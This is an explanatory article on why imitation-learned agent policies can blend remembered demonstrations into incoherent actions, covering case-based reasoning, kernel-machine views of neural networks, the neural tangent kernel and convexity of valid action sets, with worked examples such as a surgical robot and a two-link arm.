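# When interpolating between memorized cases yields incoherent actions in agents

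## What does it mean for an agent to act from remembered cases?

A trained agent is a program that learns from examples of how others acted, then chooses actions such as moving a robot arm, steering a car or issuing commands to a computer. Eventually it meets a situation that matches none of its examples. On one account, it then acts from memory by following the training examples that most resemble the situation. This often works, but it can fail when two examples resemble the situation about equally and contain different actions, because mixing them may produce an action that fits neither. For instance, a car trained on some examples of passing an obstacle on the left and others of passing it on the right can drive straight into the obstacle.

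Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, produced this failure on a real surgical robot. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in an artificial abdomen while avoiding a sensitive spot, which stood for something like a tumour. It could grasp safely on either side of the spot. The team recorded 90 demonstrations, 45 to each side, and trained a network to output one movement plan for each position of the instrument. In all 20 test runs, the robot reached for the forbidden spot in the middle. Another network in the same experiment also failed to learn both options, but it learned to go to one side and succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

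The usual explanation is that training can favour the average of the demonstrated actions. In a simple example, a movement to the left is −1, a movement to the right is +1, and training penalises the squared distance between the network's output and the demonstrated action. With equal numbers of each movement, an output of +1 is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average penalty of 2. An output of 0 is always off by 1, for an average penalty of 1. Training therefore favours 0, which is straight ahead. More data of the same kind does not help. On a simulated navigation task with two ways round the obstacles, Datres and colleagues gave the same type of network 1,000 demonstrations, and it never reached the goal without a collision.

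The network in these experiments is a policy, a learned function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A case is a pair of a situation and the action taken in it, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and expert actions. Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy demonstrated actions. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes this for a simulated car. The demonstrations record the expert's throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second, and training brings the network's output as close as possible to these values in the situations the expert met. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it observes next, so one mistake can put the car in a situation the expert never met.

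A situation unlike the ones in the training data is off-distribution. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) states the common view that behavioural cloning copies well in situations the data cover but usually generalises poorly to new ones. Poor generalisation can take many forms. An action is invalid if it breaks a constraint of the task or the world, as a collision or a malformed command does. An incoherent action is an invalid action that lies between remembered cases and carries out none of them.

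### Three meanings of "interpolation"

People sometimes say that a network "only interpolates" between its training examples. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a policy can interpolate in one sense but not the others.

In statistics, a model interpolates if it fits its training data exactly, noise included. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) discusses why such models can still predict well on new data. An old example is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar stored example and returns its answer. In the long run, and under some smoothness assumptions, its error is at most twice the best achievable. The factor of two is easiest to see when the answers are numbers with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A model that reproduces a training answer exactly also reproduces its noise, and a fresh answer at the same input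 has its own noise, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. A model that had found the true underlying function would still have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$.

"Interpolation" can also describe the input. For example, a car trained with obstacles 10 and 20 metres ahead might meet one at 15 metres. When the input is a single quantity, such as distance, interpolation means handling values between the training examples, and extrapolation means handling values outside their range. The distinction is much less clear for a camera image made of thousands of numbers, because whether a new scene lies between two old ones depends on which features one compares.

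The remaining meaning, which is the worrying one, concerns the output. The policy returns an action between those in its training data, such as the 0 between −1 and +1.

These meanings don't always apply together. A one-nearest-neighbour rule fits its data exactly and may receive an input that lies between stored cases, but its output is always one of the stored answers. The surgical robot's policy could not have fitted its data exactly, because similar instrument positions came with two different movements. Its task was the same as in the demonstrations, yet its output fell between those movements. So "it only interpolates" may mean that a policy has memorised its data or that its inputs are familiar, or it may be a warning about its actions. An in-between output can also be the right one. If an arm has learned to reach 10 and 20 centimetres, averaging works well when the cup is at 15. Whether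 a mixture does harm depends on the shape of the set of valid actions.

When an agent interpolates between two actions in an unfamiliar situation, the actions usually come from two different remembered situations. Suppose a car's training data pair obstacles on the right of the lane with passing left, and obstacles on the left with passing right. These data contain no conflict. An obstacle in the exact centre is new but resembles both sets of cases, and a policy that changes its output smoothly from one manoeuvre to the other will steer straight ahead for some obstacle position in between.

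### Case-based reasoning

Engineers were deliberately building systems that act from remembered cases long before researchers suspected neural networks of doing the same. The method grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s. The first system that might count as an example, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field its standard description, in which a system solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing what worked there, much as a physician treats a patient by recalling someone who had the same symptoms two weeks earlier.

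Case-based reasoning has four steps, which *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) expresses in symbols. A stored case is a triple $(P, S, R)$ of a problem, the solution tried, and the result.

1. Retrieve: for a new problem $\tilde P$, compute a similarity score $\rho(\tilde P, P_i)$ against every stored problem and take the $k$ cases that score highest.
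2. Reuse: build a proposed solution $\tilde S$ from the solutions in those cases.
3. Revise: find the result $\tilde R$ of the proposed solution, and if it differs from the required result $R^*$, change the solution.
4. Retain: add the solved problem to the store.

The store can also include failures. In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a drilling engineer recalls an earlier blow-out and the mistake made during it, in time to avoid repeating that mistake.

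Retrieval and reuse depend on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. This can fail when the similarity score tracks the wrong features, as it would if the physician recalled past patients by hair colour instead of symptoms. It can also fail when the score is sensible. For example, an obstacle slightly left of centre poses nearly the same problem as one slightly right of centre, but the best manoeuvres are in opposite directions.

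In its simplest form, the method is k-nearest neighbours, or k-NN, which predicts from the $k$ stored cases most similar to the query. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* measures closeness between two examples $e_1$ and $e_2$ with a weighted distance over their features $X_i$:

$$d(e_1, e_2) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i \,\bigl(X_i(e_1) - X_i(e_2)\bigr)^2}$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each feature counts, and they can determine the prediction. In one of the textbook's examples, a program predicts whether a user will read or skip an online article, based on its author, thread and length and where the user reads it. No stored case matches the new article on all four features. Six match on three, and of these, three are "reads" and three are "skips". A learner that treats length as the most informative feature discards the three "reads" cases and predicts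 "skips".

After finding the neighbours, k-NN must turn their answers into one. According to the textbook, it can use the most common answer, the average, or a weighted average in which closer cases count for more. Suppose three neighbours have steering actions −1, −1 and +1. The most common value is −1, so the car passes the obstacle on the left. The average is −1/3, so the car turns slightly left and may well hit the obstacle. Both methods use the same memory and retrieved cases, but only averaging produces a blend, which is an output formed by combining the actions of two or more cases.

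K-NN keeps its examples and does nearly all its computation when a query arrives, whereas a neural network compresses its examples into parameters during training and keeps no list of cases to look up later. Calling a network case-based is thus a claim about how its outputs relate to its training data. Part of the support for this claim comes from a mathematical result that expresses a trained network's output as a sum over training examples, weighted by a similarity function called a kernel. Case-based methods have returned in a more literal form in language-model agents that can look up stored episodes, although *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) observes that most such work still amounts to showing the model examples.

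### Adapting an old solution

Most of the difficulty is in the reuse step, because the old problem and the new one differ. In simple classification, the solution is only a label, so the system can copy it unchanged. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish k-NN-like methods, which use plain lists of feature values, from typical case-based reasoning, because a typical system can modify what it retrieves.

There are two main ways to modify an old solution. Transformational reuse edits the solution with substitution rules. *CHEF* (Hammond, 1986) describes a planner that creates new cooking plans from stored ones. It can turn a recipe for strawberry soufflé into one for raspberry soufflé by substituting the fruit. Derivational reuse takes the reasoning that led to the old solution and runs it again on the new problem. It needs no substitution rules, but it does need a record of that reasoning, including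 the options the system tried and dropped.

A planner can also combine parts of several cases. *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, by Muñoz-Avila and Cox, uses the example of a trip from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to a hotel in San Jose. One stored plan covers the journey from Cambridge to the airport in San Francisco, and another covers the journey from that airport to the hotel. Suppose that each plan includes a 30-dollar taxi ride, and that the traveller has a plane ticket and 40 dollars in cash. Each plan worked on its own, but the joined plan fails because both taxi rides draw on the same cash, and the traveller lands in San Francisco with only 10 dollars. A revise step finds this fault by working through the joined plan and comparing the outcome with the goal. In the paper's example, the repairs are to take the subway to the first airport and to add a stop at a cash machine.

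The order of steps causes similar trouble. When two goals are independent, a planner can merge their plans in almost any order, but when the goals interact, the order often determines whether the plan works. That may be one reason merging was rare. Of the planners that Muñoz-Avila and Cox reviewed, only Prodigy/Analogy merged cases. The others, including CHEF, picked a single best case and adapted it. For stir-fried beef with broccoli, CHEF had two candidates in memory, broccoli with tofu and beef with green beans, and according to CogSci Summaries it chose between them by how much extra work each would need.

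Even a single adapted case can fail. In CHEF's first attempt at beef with broccoli, the meat gave off liquid in the pan and the broccoli went soggy. CHEF could recover because it had a separate model of cause and effect in cooking. As Aamodt and Plaza describe it, the program runs each new recipe through this model, explains any failure to meet a goal, and adds steps that remove the cause. It also stores the failure so it can predict the same problem in later recipes.

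A plain neural network has no separate step of this kind. In a forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, the input passes through the layers once and the result goes to the motors. Nothing outside the network tests the proposed action in a model or sends it back for repair. A deep network might learn some checking within its layers, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Training corrected errors only on the demonstrated situations, and it ended before the agent met a new one. Frequent replanning doesn't fully replace a checking step either. The surgical robot planned ten movements at a time, made the first two, then planned again from its new position, and it still grasped the wrong tissue in every run.

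### Four ways to act in a new situation

Blending remembered actions is only one thing an agent could do in a situation its training didn't cover. For example, suppose a warehouse robot's demonstrations all show a narrow crate in the aisle, and the human driver swerved half a metre to the left in some and half a metre to the right in others. Now a wide crate blocks the aisle, and the robot can clear it only by swerving a full metre to the left.

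| Behaviour | Where the action comes from | What happens at the wide crate |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | A combination of the actions in two or more cases | The robot averages left and right and drives into the middle of the crate |
| Replay | One remembered case, nearly unchanged | The robot swerves half a metre, as in the demonstration, and clips the crate |
| Learned rule | A relation that holds across the cases, applied to the new values | The robot steers for the centre of the gap, an action found in no demonstration |
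| General disposition | A tendency that is not specific to the task, such as caution | The robot slows down or stops |

Blending and replay both end in a collision here, but replay produces a competent manoeuvre for the wrong crate. The action therefore looks purposeful and may pass any check that only compares it with what experts have done before. The surgical policy that kept to one side did well because that side was safe in every test. A disposition does not guarantee safety, since an agent may equally have learned to press on towards its goal.

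The boundaries between the four are not sharp. If the output is $w\,a_{\text{left}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{right}}$, where $a_{\text{left}}$ and $a_{\text{right}}$ are the two remembered actions, then $w = 0.5$ is a blend and $w = 0.99$ is effectively replay. One mechanism can thus produce both, depending on how steeply similarity falls off with distance. Replay can also resemble following a rule. If an agent had demonstrations for crates of every width, reproducing the nearest one would look almost the same as measuring the gap.

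Good performance on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of which of these an agent is doing. Changing the training data is more informative. If the engineers remove the left-hand demonstrations and retrain, a blending policy should shift its output to the right, while a policy that replays a right-hand case should hardly change. A policy with a rule about gaps should still steer toward a gap on the left, if the remaining cases were varied enough to teach the rule. A disposition is harder to isolate because it may come from training on quite different tasks, and the natural place to look for it is a situation that resembles none of the demonstrations.

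## In what sense is a trained neural network a weighted sum of its training examples?

One can write a trained network's output as a sum with one term for each training example. But this holds for a wide range of models, including ones that have learned a general rule, so on its own it is weak evidence that an agent blends or replays its training examples.

### Two cases and a kernel

The sum has the form of a kernel machine, an older type of model that does store its examples. It uses a kernel to score how similar each new input is to the stored ones. For a query $x$ and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the output is

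$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b$$

where $K$ is the kernel, $b$ is a constant, and training sets a coefficient $a_i$ for each example. The coefficient determines how hard the example pushes the output and in which direction, and the similarity scales that push up or down.

Suppose a policy has only two cases. The expert took action −1 in situation −1 and action +1 in situation +1. The commonly used Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, gives each case a similarity of 1 with itself and about 0.135 with the other. With $b = 0$, the machine reproduces both actions if the coefficients are about −1.16 and +1.16. A query at 0 has a similarity of about 0.61 to each case, so their contributions cancel and the output is 0, which is a collision if −1 and +1 are the two ways around an obstacle. The output is also 0 with any other kernel that gives both cases the same similarity to themselves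 and scores the query as equally similar to both.

At other queries the choice of kernel matters a great deal:

| Kernel | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as above | 0 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian, one fifth as wide | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Product, $K(x, x') = x\,x'$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the narrow Gaussian, a query at 0.5 is much more similar to the right-hand case than to the left-hand one, but its similarity to both is tiny, so the output stays near $b$, close to 0. A weighted average of neighbours, as in k-NN, would return almost exactly +1, because it divides by the total similarity and a kernel machine doesn't. The product kernel reproduces both cases and returns 2 at a query of 2, an action that neither case contains. In effect, it has learned the rule "the action equals the situation", although its output is still a sum over two stored cases.

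### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a sum of this form for neural networks. The theorem applies to any model that is trained by gradient descent and whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest.

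Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ for the output at input $x$, $y_i$ for the current output at training example $i$, and $y_i^*$ for the demonstrated action. The loss is a sum over examples, $L = \sum_i \ell(y_i^*, y_i)$. As the step size shrinks towards zero, training becomes a smooth path through parameter space, known as gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta L$$

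Now take a query $x$ that need not be in the training data. Its output changes during training because the parameters change, and the chain rule gives the rate:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

Each example affects the loss only through the model's output on that example. Applying the chain rule again therefore splits the loss gradient into one part per example:

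$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \ell'_i \,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \ell'_i = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_i}$$

If the loss is half the squared error, $\ell'_i$ is simply $y_i - y_i^*$, the amount by which the current output overshoots the demonstrated action. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i \, K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$$

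The function $K_t$ is the tangent kernel. The gradient at an input lists, for each parameter, how much the output would change if that parameter changed slightly. The kernel is large for two inputs when the same parameter changes move both outputs, so a correction at one input carries over to the other.

Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end, at time $T$, gives

$$y = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell'_i \, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

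The path kernel is the tangent kernel summed over training, $K(x, x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$. Multiplying and dividing each term by it produces the form of a kernel machine:

$$y = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b, \qquad a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}, \qquad b = f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $b$ is the output of the untrained model, and $a_i$ is the average correction for example $i$ during training, weighted toward the moments when the example was most similar to the query.

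We can check this on the two cases from before, using the one-parameter model $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$, starting at $\theta = 0$, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient of the output with respect to $\theta$ is $x$, so the tangent kernel is $x\,x'$. Gradient flow moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and integrating over training gives a contribution of $x/2$ from each case to the final output. At a query of 2, each case therefore contributes +1. This includes the left-hand case, whose action was −1, because training the model to go left at −1 also moves its output to the right at +2. Each term in the sum is the effect that training on one example has on the output at the query, and it can have the opposite sign from that example's action.

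### Does the sum show that networks memorise?

Domingos concluded from the theorem that a deep network does approximately what a kernel machine does, which is to memorise its training data and use it directly for prediction. He described the network's parameters as "a superposition of the training examples". He argued that this helps explain why networks that generalise well still often seem to replay whole training instances, and why deep networks are brittle. Kernel methods with many input dimensions get worse quickly as the query moves away from the nearest example, and deep networks often do too. He also doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, arguing that gradient descent only selects from features that the network's design already provides.

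One problem with inferring memorisation from the sum is that the coefficients depend on the query, as Domingos himself remarks. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example has the same coefficient whatever the query, and *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes this part of its definition. Without that requirement, any function $F$ can be written as a "kernel machine" that uses a single training example: take any kernel that is never zero, set $a_1 = (F(x) - b)/K(x, x_1)$, and set every other coefficient to zero. The theorem is informative because of its specific formulas for the coefficients and the kernel, which describe how corrections spread during training.

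The term $b$ also depends on the query, and it can account for most of the model's ability. Consider a robot whose policy steers for the centre of a gap, $c(x)$, plus an adjustable offset $m$, so that $f_m(x) = c(x) + m$. Training on demonstrations adjusts only $m$. The gradient with respect to $m$ is 1 at every input, so all the demonstrations are equally similar to every query, and the sum over examples reduces to one average correction. The rule about gaps is entirely in $b$. This robot could steer through kinds of gaps that appeared in no demonstration, and the theorem would apply to it just as it does to a robot that memorised its routes. For a policy that starts from a pre-trained model, $b$ is the pre-trained model's output at that query.

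Training can also produce a rule, as it did in the model $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$. The derivation uses only the chain rule, so it can't be used to tell whether a model learned a rule or memorised its examples. Trained networks do both. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Courtois and colleagues that networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases and failed on more complex tasks.

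The argument about brittleness depends on what "near" means. The path kernel compares gradients, and two inputs can have similar gradients without resembling each other. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close together in gradient space however far apart they are along the axis. Guo and colleagues tracked this kind of similarity as a network learned to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. By ordinary distance, a point's 100 nearest neighbours came from both classes. By the normalised tangent kernel, the neighbours came increasingly from the point's own class as training went on. In another test, a network learned a square wave, which jumps between two values. Inputs on either side of a jump could be very close on the axis but far apart in gradient space.

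If the best action switches from left to right at some obstacle position, training can therefore make two nearly identical positions dissimilar to the network, which narrows the range of positions where it mixes the two manoeuvres. But two scenes that differ in a way that matters for safety may also count as similar, because nothing in training required the network to separate them.

Bell and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial three-class problem and computed how much each training point contributed to its predictions. The contributions didn't follow distance from the query, and some points near the boundaries between classes contributed more than the rest of their class. In most directions, kernel values increased and estimated uncertainty fell as the query moved away from the data. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the kernel values would shrink, uncertainty would rise, and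 the prediction would fall back to $b$. An agent with the network's kind of similarity could act with full confidence in a situation unlike any of its training cases. This was a toy problem, but it shows that a network's response need not weaken with distance from the training data.

The sum describes the model's raw output, which may not be an action. The network of Bell and colleagues, for example, outputs the log probability of each class. Suppose a driving policy outputs such scores for "left" and "right", and an ambiguous obstacle gives the two options equal probability. The scores are a compromise between the training cases, but the car must still go left or right. If the policy outputs a steering angle instead, the compromise is itself the action, so the car can end up driving straight ahead.

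### Finite steps and random batches

The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, and real training takes finite ones. Bell and colleagues removed the assumption. During one step, the gradients on the training data stay as they were at the start of the step, because those are the gradients that the optimiser used. The gradient at the query keeps changing as the parameters move. So they joined the parameter settings before and after each step by a straight line, and averaged the query's gradient along that line while holding the training gradients still. With $K_s$ as the resulting kernel for step $s$ and $\varepsilon$ as the step size, the output is exactly

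$$y = b + \sum_s \sum_i a_{i,s}\,K_s(x, x_i), \qquad a_{i,s} = -\varepsilon\,\ell'_{i,s}$$

Here $\ell'_{i,s}$ is the loss derivative for example $i$ at the start of step $s$. The coefficients no longer depend on the query. To keep $b$ constant as well, the team set the network's final layer to zero before training, so the network began with the same output for every input.

This exact description requires a separate kernel machine for every training step. These merge into one if the loss derivative stays constant throughout training, as it does for the usual classification loss when the outputs are logarithms of probabilities, because the derivative then depends only on the correct label. With squared error, the derivative is the remaining error, which shrinks as the model improves. The exact description of a robot policy trained to match continuous actions by squared error is therefore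 a collection of kernel machines, one per step, with no guarantee that a single kernel could replace them.

Bell and colleagues tested the formula numerically. On the three-class problem, with 100 points along each step, it matched the network's output to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it matched closely with 200 points per step. Earlier work had approximated the path kernel with one point per step, but that version did not reproduce the network's predictions accurately. The computation also needs the saved parameters from every step and a gradient for every training example, so explaining even one decision of a large policy this way takes a lot of computation and storage.

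Most training also uses mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and optimisers that do more than follow the current gradient. Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to four common methods. For plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ examples, the output after $k$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\theta_k}(x)] = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{k\eta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde K_s(x, x_n)\,\ell'_n\,ds\right] + O(\eta)$$

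where $\tilde K_s$ is the tangent kernel along a random path that approximates the training run. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, adds a factor that fades with time. The optimisers RMSprop and Adam rescale the directions in which the kernel compares gradients. For Adam the error term is larger, of order $\sqrt{\eta}$. The proofs require smooth networks, and the widely used ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, meet this condition only piece by piece.

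The $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula is an average over the random choice of batches, which limits what the formula implies about any one agent. For example, if a driving policy is trained many times from the same initial weights, half the runs might produce a policy that always goes left and the other half one that always goes right. The expected output would then be straight ahead, even though none of the trained policies ever does that. The formula can therefore look like a blend even when each policy reproduces only one of the two actions.

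Guo and colleagues also applied the theorem to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an output in several refinement steps. The network typically predicts the noise in a partly refined sample. Its expected prediction is again the initial prediction plus a kernel-weighted sum of training errors, here over all examples and all noise levels. The researchers argue that examples at similar noise levels contribute most, because the network receives the noise level as part of its input. If a robot generates actions this way, the sum applies to one noise prediction at a time. The finished action comes from a sequence of these predictions, each depending on the last, and need not be a sum over demonstrated actions.

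### Inputs that excite untrained parameters

The formula also implies a failure distinct from blending and replay. Training can change the output at a query only as far as the query's gradient overlaps with gradients at training inputs. If the output at an unfamiliar input depends partly on parameters that no training example affected, that part stays as it was before training.

Guo and colleagues propose detecting this with what they call a rank gap. They collect the gradients at all the training inputs as the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions among them. If adding the gradients at the test inputs as further columns raises the rank, the test inputs have gradient directions that were absent from training.

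They showed this with a network of six ReLU neurons learning the line $y = 2x + 1$ from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When every neuron's threshold started at 1, the training data activated all six, no gap appeared, and the test error fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, just outside the training range, no training input activated that neuron, so its threshold never moved, but test inputs above 2 did activate it. The rank gap persisted and the test error stayed higher. In an agent, the equivalent would be an action that depends partly on the network's random initialisation, and inspecting the demonstrations wouldn't reveal its source.

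The rank itself probably would not work as a warning sign in a large policy, because a network with far more parameters than examples has room for new gradient directions almost everywhere. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel matrix of a ReLU network with at least two layers is invertible for any set of distinct points on a sphere. Every new point on the sphere therefore adds a direction, including points where the network performs well. A useful measure would have to capture how much of the query's gradient lies outside the training directions, and how much the action depends on that part.

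In their image tests, Guo and colleagues used the degree of similarity instead of the rank. A network trained on handwritten digits did relatively well on printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8, and poorly on the others. Its accuracy was higher on printed digits with higher tangent-kernel similarity to the training digits. Letters had uniformly low similarity to the digits. These experiments are small, but they suggest that gradient similarity partly indicates which unfamiliar inputs a network can handle.

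### When the similarity stays fixed

Many of the difficulties so far come from the fact that the tangent kernel changes during training. There is a limit in which it doesn't. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that, for a suitably scaled network whose layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel settles to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. Training on squared error then has a closed-form result, which St-Arnaud and colleagues give as

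$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,(y^* - y_0)$$

Here $\Theta(x, X)$ lists the query's similarity to each training input, $\Theta(X, X)$ holds the similarities of the training inputs to one another, and $y^* - y_0$ is the difference between the demonstrated actions and the untrained network's outputs. Apart from the initial output $f_0(x)$, this is a kernel machine. Theorists often set $f_0(x)$ to zero, and the output is then a weighted sum of the demonstrated actions, with weights that depend only on the situations.

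The case-based reading is strongest here. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, stress that a network's design determines the NTK before the network sees any data, so similarity cannot adapt to the task. They also cite a result that wide two-layer ReLU networks with a single input, when trained until they fit the data, come close to joining neighbouring data points with straight lines. A policy like this would blend its two manoeuvres whenever an obstacle lay between two remembered obstacle positions.

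The theory's assumptions, however, include infinite width, infinitely small learning steps, unlimited training time and parameters that hardly move from their starting values ("lazy training"). In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well the theory describes real networks. Over 50 trials, they compared networks with one and two hidden layers, each 10,000 neurons wide, with the corresponding kernels. If the equivalence held, the errors should have been similar. The networks' average error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and about 7 percent lower, at 0.192, with two. The best-matched kernels had errors of about 0.063 in both cases.

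The test favoured the kernels because Liu and colleagues generated the data from an NTK, so it doesn't show that kernels generally predict better than networks. The finite training time may also explain part of the gap. But the result does show that a network can be very wide by ordinary standards and still behave quite differently from its theoretical limit. A kernel that describes untrained networks did about as well as the NTK, so it is unclear how much the NTK captures about training.

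St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the NTK allows a network to learn internal features, because many tiny changes to neurons can add up. They were answering critics who had pointed out that individual neurons barely change in very wide networks. In a ReLU network trained on text, with layers 10,000 neurons wide, the largest change in any one neuron of the last hidden layer averaged about 0.10, while the change in the layer as a whole was 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. The single-neuron change was small, but it did not shrink between these two widths, although the infinite-width limit would require it to. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the similarity between two inputs, as measured in the last hidden layer, changes during training even when that layer becomes infinitely wide.

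Another criticism was that very deep networks in this limit give the same answer whatever the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that matching the depth and stopping time to the size of the dataset avoids this. They recommend the NTK as a baseline and as a stand-in for networks too large to train. These uses are reasonable, but they don't make ordinary networks equivalent to fixed-kernel machines. Even in the limit they study, the kernel in the output formula stays fixed, though the hidden layer may change.

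Feature learning, often defined as a substantial change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) during training, gives networks a large advantage on some tasks. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their own NTKs on staircase functions, in which each term builds on the last, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two performed comparably up to about 10,000 examples. How well a fixed measure of similarity describes a network therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

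Göring and colleagues found that a large kernel change doesn't reliably indicate that a network has learned something general, or a small one that it is matching cases. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and with randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Their measure of kernel change didn't distinguish between the two kinds of labels. On the staircase functions it did show a difference at first, but rescaling the network's output removed it while leaving the prediction error largely unaffected.

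## When is a mixture of two valid actions invalid?

Averaging valid actions is always safe when the set of valid actions is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. In symbols, for any two actions $a$ and $b$ in the valid set $V$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$w\,a + (1-w)\,b \in V$$

The set of valid actions is convex if every weighted average of two valid actions is also valid, so a set that isn't convex contains at least one pair with an invalid average. In a convex set, averages of three or more valid actions are valid too, because one can build them up two at a time.

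Averaging two legal speeds on a road with a 50 km/h limit always gives another legal speed, because legal speeds form a convex set. The swerves that clear an obstacle do not form a convex set, because there is a gap between those to the left and those to the right. A mixture of two such swerves is invalid only if it falls in that gap, so averaging two left-hand swerves of different sizes still gives a valid one.

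Convexity also depends on how the designers represent an action. Compass headings of 350 and 10 degrees both point almost due north, but the average of the two numbers is 180, which is due south. If the policy instead outputs each heading as a point on a circle, the average lies to the north.

Robot arms have a similar problem, because many arms can reach the same point with the elbow bent either way. Datres and colleagues give this as a standard example of harmful averaging. Suppose an arm has two links of length 1, with its shoulder at the origin. If $\theta_1$ is the angle of the upper link and $\theta_2$ is the bend at the elbow, the hand is at

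$$x = \cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2), \qquad y = \sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

The target is at (1, 1), and the demonstrations contain both ways of reaching it:

| Joint angles | Elbow position | Hand position |
|---|---|---|
| (0°, 90°) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (90°, −90°) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average: (45°, 0°) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) |

A two-link arm with links of length 1 can reach a target at (1, 1) with its elbow bent either way. Averaging the joint angles of these two poses straightens the arm, and the hand overshoots the target by about 0.59. Even a 90/10 mixture misses by about 0.20. But if the policy outputs hand positions and leaves the joint angles to a separate controller, both demonstrations contain the same action, (1, 1), so their average is also (1, 1).

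### Why squared error leads to the average

The swerve example with −1 and +1 is a special case of a general result. In a situation $s$, let $A$ be the demonstrated action, which varies because experts don't always do the same thing, and let $\mu(s)$ be its mean. If the policy outputs $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|a - A\|^2 \,\big|\, s\big] = \|a - \mu(s)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|A - \mu(s)\|^2 \,\big|\, s\big]$$

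The cross term disappears because deviations from the mean average to zero. The last term measures how much the experts vary, and the policy can't change it. The best output is therefore $a = \mu(s)$, the conditional mean, and a flexible network with enough data will come close to it.

The conditional mean is a weighted average of demonstrated actions. If those actions are valid and the valid set is convex, the mean is valid too. Otherwise, it may fall outside all of the modes (the separate clusters of valid actions in that situation). Its position depends on the proportions in the data. For example, if left is coded as −1 and right as 1, and nine in ten experts swerve right while the rest swerve left, the mean is 0.8. Whether the car then clears the obstacle depends on the obstacle's width.

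Predicting a bell curve over actions instead of a single action does not solve this. Datres and colleagues note that fitting one bell curve by maximum likelihood also puts its centre at the conditional mean. If the policy learns the width as well, the curve spreads out to cover both modes, but its most likely action still lies between them.

Penalising the absolute distance instead of its square changes the best output from the mean to the median. For a single steering value, this helps when one side has a majority. If 60 percent of the demonstrations are at +1, the median is +1. With an even split, every output from −1 to +1 has the same expected penalty, so a middle output still minimises the loss.

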